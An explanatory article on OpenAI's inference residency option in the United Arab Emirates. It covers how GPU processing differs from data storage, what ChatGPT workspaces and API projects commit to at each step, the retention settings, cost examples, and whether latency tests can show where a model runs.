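# OpenAI's inference residency in the United Arab Emirates

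## What inference residency is and how it reached the UAE

Inference residency is a commitment by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to use only processors in a region the customer chooses when running its AI models on that customer's material. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that customers could choose the United Arab Emirates. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that the only other regions with this option are the United States and Europe.

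OpenAI offers inference residency to "eligible" customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies and public bodies, and ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities and other places of education. Eligible users of the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, can also get it, but ordinary ChatGPT subscribers cannot. In the help article that sets out the terms, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI refers anyone unsure of their eligibility to its sales team.

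In late 2025, OpenAI began offering UAE customers data residency, which means it stores their content inside the country. Customers must have data residency before they can add inference residency. Farouk El Hamzawi, OpenAI's head of enterprise for the Middle East and North Africa, described the addition as "greater control over where AI workloads are executed" in a statement published by tbreak.

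### Storing content and running a model on it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer sets the weights during training, a long and costly process in which a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Inference is the use of the finished model. A program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. It combines these with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A one-page answer takes several hundred repetitions, and the weights stay the same throughout.

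Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images in video games. They suit AI because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do the work around a request, such as checking the user's login and choosing a server.

A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which is usually more than a single GPU's memory holds, so operators spread one copy over several GPUs. A company therefore needs GPUs in each country where it offers inference, and it has to put a copy of every model it offers there on those machines. This may be part of the reason UAE customers have had few models to choose from. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI offered them only GPT-5.2, a model from the previous December. By 30 October the ChatGPT list had changed to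 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, according to a later version of OpenAI's help article, and by 26 November it had changed to the GPT-5.6 family.

Storage is separate from inference. Data "at rest" is data saved on a disk, such as chat history, uploaded files and saved images. Storing it doesn't require a GPU, so the disk can be in one country and the GPUs in another. For example, an employee in Dubai might upload a contract to ChatGPT and ask for a summary. If the employer has only UAE storage, OpenAI keeps the contract, the question and the summary on disks in the UAE, but it may send a copy of the contract's text to GPUs abroad to generate the summary.

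Encryption does not close this gap. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) said that customers could bring their own encryption keys for content at rest. These keys protect stored files, but the servers have to decrypt a contract before the model can summarise it.

Processing and storage are less distinct than the two product names suggest. In its API documentation, as of 23 November 2026, OpenAI warns customers in regions without local inference that it may process their content elsewhere and store it there temporarily. The documentation also describes prompt caching, which avoids repeating calculations on recently processed text by letting the GPU machines hold encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours. The location of the GPUs therefore also determines where some short-lived traces of the content are stored.

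Customers in regulated industries noticed the difference between where data is stored and where it is processed before most of the press did. Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf’s AI maturity test, according to OpenAI* reports that when compliance teams in Gulf banks hear where a vendor stores their data, they tend to ask where it processes the data too.

OpenAI's inference residency in the UAE covers only GPU work, not everything that happens to a prompt. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* opened by reporting that customers could keep model execution "entirely within national borders", but later noted that CPU work may run elsewhere. OpenAI states in its help article that inference residency does not guarantee that all processing stays in the region. For example, extracting the text from an uploaded PDF is CPU work and may happen in another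 country, even when the file contains the material that the customer wants to keep in the UAE.

OpenAI offers local inference in fewer regions than local storage, which suggests how much harder it is to provide. The company stores ChatGPT content in ten regions, but in seven of them (Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) it doesn't commit to running the model on local GPUs. The API documentation shows the same split and calls local inference "regional processing". The UAE region is a single country, while the European region covers 31 (the European Economic Area plus Switzerland), so a hospital in Madrid knows that the model runs somewhere in that area but can't assume that it runs in Spain.

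OpenAI does not explain in its help article or API documentation why it offered inference residency in the UAE before Japan or Britain. Middle East AI News suggested that OpenAI saw enough demand and infrastructure there to justify dedicated GPUs. That is plausible, given the company's part in Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt data centre planned for Abu Dhabi.

### From European storage to Emirati GPUs

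OpenAI made its first data residency offer, covering Europe, on 5 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), API customers could have their requests processed in Europe, but only for eligible functions and in newly created projects. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers could have their data stored at rest in Europe if they set up a new workspace (an organisation's ChatGPT environment, with its users and settings). A bank in Frankfurt that built a chatbot on the API could therefore keep the computation in Europe, but OpenAI made no such commitment for the ChatGPT conversations of the bank's staff.

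On 27 October 2025, according to an update to its February post, OpenAI extended data storage to nine more regions, including the UAE, for eligible API customers and new ChatGPT workspaces. tbreak later dated the UAE storage option to September 2025, which does not fit OpenAI's chronology. OpenAI publicized the expansion on 25 November with a post for customers worldwide and a separate press release for the Emirates. The release, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *OpenAI expands data residency to the United Arab Emirates*, described only the storage of data at rest. An OpenAI representative told the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National that the service was already live and free of charge, Cabral reported the same day in *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*.

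Much of the coverage blurred the difference between storing customers' data in a country and processing it there. Cabral explained data residency as a system in which data is "stored and processed" within a country's borders, which was more than OpenAI had offered. The technology site VentureBeat listed the countries in which customers could now have their data "processed", but clarified a few lines later that the option applied to data at rest and that OpenAI's documentation offered inference residency only in the United States. OpenAI's own wording added to the confusion. Its November post described API requests from regional projects as "handled in-region" but explained the phrase only in terms of storage.

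A UAE organisation that opened a ChatGPT workspace at the end of 2025 could have its conversations stored in the UAE, but OpenAI made no commitment about the location of the GPUs that generated the answers. At the time, OpenAI promised to keep GPU processing within a region only for the United States. Emirati prompts did not necessarily go there, since OpenAI could use GPUs wherever it had them.

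On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in-region GPU inference "in the U.S. or Europe" for eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers and for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations. The documentation already listed the American option in November, so Europe was probably the new part. European ChatGPT customers had waited more than eleven months for local inference after getting local storage. The wait in the UAE was shorter, at most a little over seven months, but its exact length depends on a launch date that OpenAI has left unclear.

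### When the UAE service began

Press reports on 12 and 13 August 2026 treated the UAE service as new. Middle East AI News' *This week's top stories* listed it among the events of 9 to 15 August, and the outlet's own report described OpenAI as switching the service on.

Inference residency was available in the UAE well before that. A copy of OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* from 6 June 2026 lists the UAE, alongside Europe and the United States, among the regions where inference residency is "currently available". The UAE entry lists GPT-5.2 as the only model, for both the API and ChatGPT, and excludes image generation and searches of OpenAI's internal index. OpenAI had last edited the article the day before, but may have added the UAE earlier. By 23 July, still before the August reports, a Fast Company Middle East article on El Hamzawi and the Gulf banks described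 inference residency as something OpenAI had introduced earlier in the year.

In the 31 August version of the article, GPT-5.2 was still the only model listed for the UAE, as in June. OpenAI had added improved memory, the ChatGPT Work agent and the GPT-Live voice system to the list of features that did not work there. All three were new products, which had reached business customers between 25 June and 23 July according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The service described in the entry had not expanded since June. This also suggests that the August news was publicity for an existing service, perhaps with wider access to it, since OpenAI decides on eligibility customer by customer.

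OpenAI does not seem to have published an official start date. Its release notes from October 2025 to 26 October 2026 contain no entry for the launch. They mention UAE inference residency only on 26 October 2026, in a remark that the new GPT-6.1 Terra model does not support it. The missing entry is weak evidence about timing, because OpenAI also left out the January launch for the United States and Europe and the storage expansion of the previous autumn. The February 2025 post, where the company had logged its earlier residency milestones, still had no UAE inference update on 1 September 2026. No dated OpenAI announcement from August has turned up either. Middle East AI News credits its story only to "OpenAI", and El Hamzawi's quotation in tbreak reads like part of a press statement.

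On 16 January 2026 OpenAI listed only the United States and Europe for inference residency. By 6 June it had added the UAE, so the service most likely opened to its first customers there between those dates. But a company can publish a help article before it has the capacity to serve everyone who asks, and the June copy does not show how many organisations, if any, were then running their prompts on GPUs in the Emirates.

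## A ChatGPT workspace set to the UAE

A company that wants GPUs in the UAE to generate its employees' ChatGPT Enterprise answers first needs a workspace with data residency there. OpenAI sets the storage region when it creates a workspace. In each version of its help article from June to November 2026, OpenAI offers the choice of region to "new" Enterprise and Edu customers and describes no way to move an existing workspace. A company whose workspace already stores content elsewhere has to ask the sales team about its options.

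Inference residency can apparently be turned on later. By 30 October, OpenAI had added a sentence to the article saying that changes to this setting apply only to new conversations. If the insurer turns it on in the middle of a project, an employee who continues an existing conversation will still be working under the old setting, so it would help to tell staff to start new ones.

An administrator can check both settings in ChatGPT on the web, under Workspace settings and then General. The Workspace details section, below the organisation and workspace IDs, lists the data residency region and, if OpenAI has configured it, the inference residency region. The insurer needs to see the United Arab Emirates for both. If only the data residency region appears, OpenAI has made no commitment about where the GPUs are, and if the section is missing, the workspace has neither kind of residency. Administrators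 can't change the regions there. OpenAI describes no way for them to find out where the GPUs were for a particular answer, so the customer has to trust OpenAI about the location.

Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, can store their content in any of the ten storage regions, including the UAE, but can get inference residency only in the United States. Since storage and inference have to be in the same region, an AWS Marketplace customer that stores its content in the UAE can't have inference residency anywhere. OpenAI had documented this restriction by 26 November. It was not in the 30 October version, but the rule itself may be older.

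ChatGPT Business, which OpenAI sells mainly to smaller companies, does not qualify for inference residency. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* describes a choice of storage region that the company is introducing gradually. The choice does not affect where ChatGPT generates answers, and OpenAI keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States whatever region the customer picks.

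OpenAI includes data residency in the Enterprise and Edu plans at no additional cost. Its article mentions only data residency when discussing pricing, but lists no separate charge for inference residency, and tbreak treated the two together when it discussed cost. The API is priced separately. To use local GPUs, the insurer gives up some choice of models and features.

### From login to backup

An employee at the insurer logs in, uploads a contract as a PDF and asks whether one of its clauses complies with the central bank's latest rules. ChatGPT reads the contract, searches the web for the rules and writes an answer, which stays in the employee's chat history. The table applies the 26 November version of the help article to each step.

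| Step | What happens | Does OpenAI commit to keeping it in the UAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | OpenAI checks who the employee is | No. It may also store login data abroad |
| Routing | Servers direct the request and coordinate the later steps | No |
| Text extraction | A program running on CPUs pulls the text out of the PDF | No |
| GPU inference | The model processes the contract and the question, and generates a search query and the answer | Yes, for supported models and features |
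| Web search | An outside provider receives the query and returns results | No. The provider's own terms apply |
| Storage | OpenAI saves the PDF, the question and the answer | Yes |
| Backup | OpenAI makes further copies of the saved content | Yes |

Text extraction is probably the most awkward gap for the insurer, because it handles the whole contract, whereas a login involves little more than the employee's identity. A PDF consists largely of instructions for placing characters on a page, which a program has to turn into running text before the model can use it. By 31 August, OpenAI was giving text extraction from PDF and Word files as an example of work that might happen outside the region. In June, it had named only authentication, authorisation, routing and orchestration, in a list it described as incomplete. Extraction may well have worked the same way in June, but a customer reading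 the article then had less warning of it.

OpenAI also says it automatically deletes data held temporarily outside the region once the data is no longer needed, but it gives no time limit. The insurer's lawyers can conclude from these terms only that the contract may have left the country temporarily.

The employee could try to avoid extraction by pasting the contract's text into the message box. The request would still be routed, and OpenAI does not specify whether a prompt's text can pass through a router abroad. Since 4 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT has converted pastes of more than 10,000 characters into attachments, although the user can move the text back into the message with a click.

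The GPU work may take place in several rounds. For a long document, ChatGPT can first calculate embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage and help a program find the relevant ones. OpenAI counts this as inference, so it stays in the UAE. Indexing, which organises material for quick lookup, is among the tasks OpenAI says may happen elsewhere. The model then runs on local GPUs to process the question together with the text from the contract and, if the answer requires current information, to generate a search query.

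The model's query, which may contain a company name or a phrase from the contract, then goes to an outside search provider. The GPUs in the UAE process the search results with the rest of the input and produce the answer.

An administrator can stop these queries to an outside provider by switching off external search, either with the workspace's search controls or with Lockdown Mode, which restricts features that use the network. But the insurer's employee would then have no search at all, because OpenAI does not support its alternative, an offline search of its own internal index, under UAE inference residency.

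The same applies to connected services. If the contract is in the insurer's Google Drive, ChatGPT can fetch it, but Google's terms govern where Google stores and processes it. OpenAI's release notes describe a partial workaround, introduced in February 2026, that let OpenAI copy material from Google Drive and GitHub into ChatGPT in advance and store the copy in the customer's chosen region. OpenAI retired this syncing for individual users in August and for administrators in October, and directed customers to apps that query the outside service in real time. It is also replacing custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with an organisation's own instructions, with plugins that can combine instructions and connected apps. Residency covers only the content on OpenAI's side of a plugin.

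Once the answer is complete, OpenAI saves the conversation and the uploaded file in the UAE. It also keeps backups there, a commitment that appears in the August version of the article but not in June's. OpenAI may store billing information, the workspace's name and settings, usage statistics, and logs without content elsewhere. If the employee downloads the answer to a laptop, OpenAI's commitment does not cover that copy.

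If the employee turns the answer into a small website with ChatGPT Sites, the UAE setting does not control where OpenAI stores and hosts it. OpenAI announced on 15 October that it would store and host new Sites in the workspace's region if that region was the United States or the EU. Workspaces in other regions can use Sites, but without regional storage or hosting. OpenAI normally disables features that residency does not support, so this exception is easy to miss. An administrator in the UAE who wants everything stored in the country has to keep Sites switched off.

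Residency also limits sharing and, for universities, exporting. Members of a workspace with data residency can't open a custom GPT to "Anyone", and only users in the same data residency region can use the GPTs they share. In June, OpenAI began letting members of ChatGPT Edu workspaces export their conversations, for example to keep them after graduation, but only if the workspace had no data residency configuration.

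### What the press reports promised

Middle East AI News used the phrase "entirely within national borders" to describe model execution, and for GPU work this matches what OpenAI promises. But in explaining why this mattered, the outlet wrote that banks, hospitals and government bodies need assurance that "the data processing itself never leaves the country", which suggests that inference residency provides that assurance. OpenAI's help article explicitly declines to promise this.

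Other reports had the same problem. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Enables Inference Residency for UAE Enterprise and Education Users* said that customers could keep "model processing within national borders". According to tbreak, prompts and responses were "processed in-region rather than shipped abroad". Both statements are right about the step where the model generates an answer, but the insurer's search query goes to an outside provider, and its PDF may go abroad for text extraction. tbreak did mention further down that non-GPU processing could leave the country.

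Middle East AI News and MENA Startup Digest both listed image-generation inputs and outputs among the content that UAE inference residency covered. But in August, workspaces with that setting could not generate images, as Middle East AI News noted a few lines later. Some of the confusion probably came from OpenAI's article, which lists the content the company stores in a region and then describes inference residency as covering the same categories.

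El Hamzawi, OpenAI's regional head of enterprise, told Fast Company Middle East that the service creates "a closed regional loop for both data storage and processing" and would let OpenAI work with many more highly regulated organisations. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the help article, which allows four of the seven steps in the insurer's example to take place elsewhere. He may have meant only the GPU work, and he did call the service an early milestone. But a compliance officer who took "closed regional loop" literally would expect more than OpenAI commits to.

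### How the limits changed from June to November

OpenAI revised the UAE entry in its help article several times in 2026. The table compares four copies of the entry and gives the date of each copy. A change could have taken effect at any time between one copy and the next, or before OpenAI updated the article.

| | 6 June | 31 August | 30 October | 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 family |
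| Image generation | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Exclusion gone |
| ChatGPT Work | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded | Exclusion gone |
| Internal search | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Improved memory | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| GPT-Live | Not yet launched | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Workspace agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
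| Dots | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in three versions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described Sol as the most powerful, Luna as built for speed, and Terra as between the two. Luna reached UAE workspaces before the other versions, probably in mid-October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still described GPT-5.6 as unsupported under UAE inference residency in a copy from 17 October, which OpenAI had last edited a week earlier. OpenAI had last edited the 30 October copy of the residency article nine days earlier. If both pages were accurate when last edited, Luna became available between about 10 and 21 October.

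OpenAI describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and in October was making it the default on the free plan. For some weeks, Luna was also the newest model that a paying organisation could run on UAE GPUs, although the organisation also had GPT-5.5. A cheaper model usually needs less GPU capacity, which may be why Luna came first. It is less clear how employees could use it. OpenAI said on its models page that users could select Luna only in ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, not in standard ChatGPT conversations, and Work was still closed to these workspaces. Employees may have used Luna in Codex, or their model menu may have been different.

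By 26 November, UAE workspaces had the whole GPT-5.6 family, including Sol. They still lagged behind OpenAI's latest releases, but by less than before. GPT-5.6 was about four and a half months old by then, while GPT-5.2, the only model available to them at the end of August, had been more than eight months old at that time. OpenAI had begun introducing GPT-6 in Enterprise workspaces on 7 October.

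These limits depend on the workspace's settings, not on where its users are. OpenAI made this explicit when it excluded GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for Work and Codex. An employee in Dubai whose company has only UAE storage can use that model if the company allows it, but someone whose company has UAE inference residency can't use it even on a trip to London. At present, an organisation that wants a commitment to local GPUs therefore can't have the newest models.

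OpenAI includes image inputs and outputs in the content that residency covers. It used to exclude image generation in the UAE but now lists no exceptions there, so image generation should run on UAE GPUs.

It is less certain that residency covers ChatGPT Work, an agent that carries out longer tasks, such as researching a subject and producing a report or spreadsheet, and can use connected apps and files. OpenAI removed the line that excluded Work, but its list of covered features does not name Work. In the same article, OpenAI warns that new features are not eligible unless it explicitly identifies them as supported. Conversations are on the list, and a conversation in Work may count as one. An organisation that plans to give Work confidential files should confirm this with OpenAI first.

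Codex has also become eligible for residency. In June it was ineligible in every region. By the end of August OpenAI supported residency for the Codex app and command-line version but not the web version, and by 26 November it listed Codex among the covered features without excluding the web version.

Members of a workspace with UAE inference residency still lack some substantial features. They have only the older saved memories, not improved memory, which draws on earlier conversations to make answers more relevant. They also can't use workspace agents, which carry out repeated tasks across an organisation's apps, sometimes on a schedule. OpenAI made these agents generally available in May but didn't list them as a UAE exclusion until the November copy. The earlier copies didn't list them as covered either, so the new line probably records an existing limit.

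New Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can keep their long-term data in any of the storage regions, including the UAE, if they are in eligible Enterprise workspaces. Their inference residency covers only Europe and the United States. An organisation with UAE storage but not UAE inference residency can have Dots whose saved data stays in the country while the model runs elsewhere. If the organisation turns on UAE inference residency, its staff presumably can't use Dots at all.

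OpenAI also softened its wording in the November version. Up to 30 October, it wrote that inference residency "guarantees" that GPU work on the covered content runs in the selected region. By 26 November it had changed "guarantees" to "keeps", although it still tells customers in the introduction that they can "ensure" this. The edit may be purely stylistic. A help article is not a contract, so a customer that needs a guarantee should look for one in its agreement with OpenAI.

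For customers who want stricter controls, OpenAI refers to a roadmap for "broader compute residency options". These could presumably cover CPU work such as text extraction. In June and August, OpenAI described the roadmap as "being actively developed". From October it said only that the roadmap "is still being developed", and it has given no date.

Workspaces with UAE inference residency still can't use the GPT-Live voice system, but those that had the older Advanced Voice could keep it. On 10 November, OpenAI announced in *Թողարկման նշումներ* (2026), the Armenian edition of its release notes, that it would end Advanced and Standard Voice on 11 December 2026. Advanced Voice will remain only for live video and screen sharing, until GPT-Live can handle them. In the 26 November copy of the help article, OpenAI was still directing UAE workspaces to Advanced Voice. Unless OpenAI makes an exception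 or brings GPT-Live to the UAE by 11 December, members of these workspaces will no longer be able to hold ordinary spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

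## An API project that uses the UAE endpoint

A bank in Abu Dhabi might want its own software to read and sort customers' complaints and draft replies. The software would connect to OpenAI's models through the API, which has different terms from a ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI names its API documentation as the source of truth on data residency for API customers, so the bank should follow the documentation if a help article differs from it.

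### From sales approval to the first request

As of 23 November 2026, the bank first has to ask OpenAI's sales team whether it is eligible for data residency. It then needs an additional approval, which OpenAI mentions only for the UAE. OpenAI publishes no criteria for this approval and doesn't say how long it takes.

The bank also needs approval for one of two retention settings, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, which limit what OpenAI keeps after a request. OpenAI requires one of them in every region outside the United States, together with a signed contract amendment on retention. With either setting, the bank becomes responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. If the software must read images, such as photographs of receipts, the bank needs approval for an "enhanced" version of its setting.

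Once OpenAI has approved all this, an administrator chooses the retention setting in the account's data controls, for the whole organisation or for individual projects. The administrator then creates a new project and selects the UAE as its region. OpenAI describes selecting a region only for new projects, so a bank with an existing project would probably have to recreate it.

Finally, the bank's programmers direct the software's requests to ae.api.openai.com instead of the general address, api.openai.com. OpenAI tells customers to use the regional address for every request.

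OpenAI also lets customers choose the processing region for each request. The customer keeps a project with "Global" geography and changes only the address. OpenAI's examples use the American and European addresses, but its stated conditions don't exclude the UAE. This is riskier for a bank, because OpenAI doesn't limit where it processes requests sent from a Global project to the general address. If a programmer leaves "ae" out of the address, OpenAI could process a customer's complaint abroad.

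### What OpenAI may still keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which can contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Some endpoints, the separate functions of the API, also save what OpenAI calls application state, such as an earlier answer that the software may retrieve later.

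Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, with an exception for some images and files, but doesn't stop OpenAI from saving application state. If the bank uses the Responses endpoint, OpenAI saves each answer for at least 30 days unless the software switches storage off. Zero Data Retention switches storage off for every request, even if the software has it turned on. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, a programmer can get much the same result on this endpoint by switching storage off in every request, but Zero Data Retention also protects the bank if the programmer forgets.

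| What OpenAI may keep | Modified Abuse Monitoring | Zero Data Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in abuse logs | No | No |
| Answers from the Responses endpoint | At least 30 days, unless the software switches storage off | No |
| Answers to background requests | About 10 minutes, or the standard period if the software asks for storage | About 10 minutes |
| Uploaded files and searchable file indexes | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
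| Encrypted cache on GPU machines | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Images flagged as possible child abuse material | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

Background requests let software submit a long task and collect the answer later, so OpenAI has to save the answer in the meantime. In its August documentation, OpenAI told customers who need Zero Data Retention not to use background requests, although the API still accepted them.

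The prompt cache should be in the UAE when the model runs there, but customers have limited control over how the cache is kept. If the bank's software requests a memory-only cache for GPT-5.5, the API returns an error. For GPT-5.6 models, the bank can set a minimum lifetime for the cache, but this doesn't shorten the 24-hour maximum.

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a customer submits them. If its software flags an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, regardless of the customer's retention setting. OpenAI doesn't specify where it stores these images or where the reviewers are. If the software flags an image by mistake, an OpenAI reviewer might see a hospital's clinical photograph of a child.

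OpenAI may also withdraw either setting from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that people normally can't review. When it is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged content and have people review it. In Europe, OpenAI accepts these arrangements as a basis for data residency. For the UAE, it lists only the two original settings and doesn't explain whether a customer who lost them could keep using the region.

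The limits on location don't cover system data, which OpenAI may store outside the UAE. System data includes schemas, the templates that software often gives the model for its answers, with named fields such as "customer_id" and "complaint_type". The bank should therefore keep confidential information out of the field names.

### Stored in the UAE but processed elsewhere

A UAE project can use many services whose models don't run in the UAE. For these services, OpenAI stores any saved content in the UAE but may process it abroad. The table combines the UAE entry of 23 November with a full list of endpoints from OpenAI's documentation of 24 August.

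| Service | Stores content in the UAE | Models that run in the UAE | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Yes | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 November |
| Responses | Yes | GPT-5.2 | 24 August |
| Embeddings | Yes | text-embedding-3-large | 24 August |
| Batch jobs | Yes | None | 23 November |
| Speech recognition and generation | Yes | None | 23 November |
| Image generation and editing | Yes | None | 24 August |
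| Moderation | Yes | None | 24 August |
| File search, web search and Code Interpreter | Yes | None | 24 August |
| Realtime voice | No | None | 24 August |

Chat Completions and Responses both generate text, but Responses is newer and gives the model access to more tools. In November, OpenAI listed the three UAE models for Chat Completions. It had treated the two endpoints alike in August, so it has probably added the same models to Responses. Developers should still check the full UAE entry before building on Responses.

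The API list also differs from the one for ChatGPT. On 23 November the API entry included only Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, but by 26 November UAE workspaces in ChatGPT had the whole family.

The choice of model can therefore change where processing takes place, even if the project and the address stay the same. Suppose a programmer at the bank replaces GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI supported Sol for storage in every region, but it did not list Sol for UAE processing then or in November. OpenAI doesn't say whether the API would reject the request or run it abroad. It warns that support for regional storage "does not imply support for regional processing", which suggests that the API would accept the request. The bank can prevent processing abroad by having its software accept only models on the UAE processing list.

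The bank needs to take the same care with tools. It may want replies to follow an internal rulebook, and the easiest way is to upload the rulebook to OpenAI's file search, which finds relevant passages for the model. In August, OpenAI offered local processing for file search only in the United States and Europe.

The bank could build the search itself instead. It would send passages from the rulebook to the UAE embeddings endpoint and keep the embeddings in its own database. When a complaint arrived, the software would find the closest passages and send them with the complaint to Chat Completions. All the GPU work would then run on endpoints that OpenAI lists for UAE processing, but the bank would have to build and maintain more software.

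A developer might also add OpenAI's moderation service without considering where it runs. Companies use it to check messages for threats or sexual content before a model answers them. In a UAE project, OpenAI may run that check abroad, even though the bank wanted to process the text locally.

### What local processing costs

OpenAI charges 10% more at its data residency endpoints for eligible models released on or after 5 March 2026. Of the three text models that run in the UAE, the surcharge applies to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is exempt.

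Suppose the bank processes 100,000 complaints a month. Each request has 2,000 input tokens, including the instructions, and produces a 300-token reply. The monthly total is 200 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. The prices per million tokens come from three OpenAI model pages, *GPT-5.2*, *GPT-5.5* and *GPT-5.6 Luna*.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Monthly cost before surcharge | Surcharge | Total |
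|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $770 | None | $770 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1,900 | $190 | $2,090 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $76 | $7.60 | $83.60 |

The choice of model affects the bill far more than the surcharge does. GPT-5.5 costs 25 times as much as Luna for the same number of tokens. However, OpenAI compares Luna to the "nano" models, the smallest in its earlier GPT-5 families. Luna may be good enough to sort complaints but not to draft a reply to a complicated one.

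The cost difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 can also be larger than the table shows. Both models can generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. GPT-5.2 generates them only if the customer turns reasoning on, whereas GPT-5.5 uses a medium amount of reasoning by default. If GPT-5.5 used 500 reasoning tokens per complaint, the bank would pay another $1,650 a month, including the surcharge.

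The limited choice of models also raises the bank's bill. OpenAI's price list *Flagship models*, captured on 21 November, prices the much newer GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, the bank's tokens would cost $700 a month at the general address, about a third of what they cost with GPT-5.5 in the UAE.

OpenAI generally charges half price for batch jobs, which suit work that can wait, but it doesn't process them in the UAE. The bank could run its complaints through GPT-5.5 overnight as a batch job at the general address for about $950, compared with $2,090 for ordinary requests on UAE GPUs.

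### Where OpenAI decrypts a request

The bank's software encrypts each request with TLS before sending it over the internet. The first server that handles the request for OpenAI decrypts it before passing it on towards the model, so that server briefly holds the complaint as readable text.

For its American and European addresses, OpenAI commits to doing this decryption inside the region, using a service from the network company Cloudflare. It makes no such commitment for ae.api.openai.com, the address for the UAE, which is the only other region with local inference.

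Under OpenAI's published terms, a server in another country could decrypt a complaint and send it to a GPU in the UAE, because inference residency covers only the GPU work. OpenAI may well decrypt UAE requests inside the UAE anyway. The bank could ask OpenAI which country it decrypts requests in, which company runs the server, and whether it will put the answers in the contract.

The bank's data can also leave the UAE because of where the bank's own systems are. OpenAI excludes transfers and storage abroad that result from the location of the customer's users or servers. If the bank runs its complaints software on a rented server in Ireland, every complaint leaves the UAE before OpenAI receives it.

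### What response times can show

The bank can check its project's region, the address its software uses and the model it requests, but none of these shows where the GPU is. Its engineers might try to work out the GPU's location from how quickly answers arrive, since no signal can travel faster than light.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, the limit that *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses in explaining such tests. In glass fibre it covers about 200. Frankfurt, a common location for European data centres, is roughly 4,840 kilometres from Abu Dhabi in a straight line. The shortest possible round trip by fibre is therefore:

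2 × 4,840 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond ≈ 48 milliseconds

Cables don't follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay. A route twice as long as the straight line would take at least 97 milliseconds. Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* gives a higher figure of 200 to 400 milliseconds of extra delay when customers in the region use models abroad. Telnyx sells its own inference service in Dubai and doesn't break this figure down by destination, so it is weak evidence of the delay to Frankfurt.

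Even these delays are short compared with the time a model takes to answer. In May 2026, Price Per Token, a site that compares AI services, reported that GPT-5.2 took a median of 0.75 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 68 tokens per second. At that pace, a 300-token reply takes about 5.2 seconds in total.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Minimum round trip from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt | 0.05 seconds |
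| The same trip by a route twice as long | 0.10 seconds |
| Telnyx's figure for delay when using models abroad | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |
| GPT-5.2's first token | 0.75 seconds |
| A complete 300-token reply | 5.2 seconds |

The minimum trip to Frankfurt takes about as long as GPT-5.2 takes to generate three tokens. The distance adds little delay to each later token, because the GPU sends each one without waiting for the customer to confirm the previous one.

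Differences in workload can easily outweigh a delay of this size. For example, a lightly used GPU in Frankfurt might produce its first token in 0.4 seconds, and the network might add 0.1. The bank would then see the answer begin after 0.5 seconds, which is sooner than if it used a busy GPU in Abu Dhabi that took 0.75 seconds. Cached prompts, shorter instructions and faster chips can have the same effect.

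A quick connection doesn't show that the GPU is in the UAE either, because a simple network test measures only the distance to the server that decrypts requests. If that server is in Dubai, it can respond to the test within a few milliseconds and still forward the prompt to a GPU anywhere.

If the bank sent new text to the embeddings endpoint and got the result back in less than 48 milliseconds, it would know that the embedding had been calculated much closer than Frankfurt, because a signal could not travel there and back in that time. Large language models are too slow for this test, but an embedding takes much less calculation. A fast result would apply only to that request and that model, and a slower one would not show where the calculation took place.

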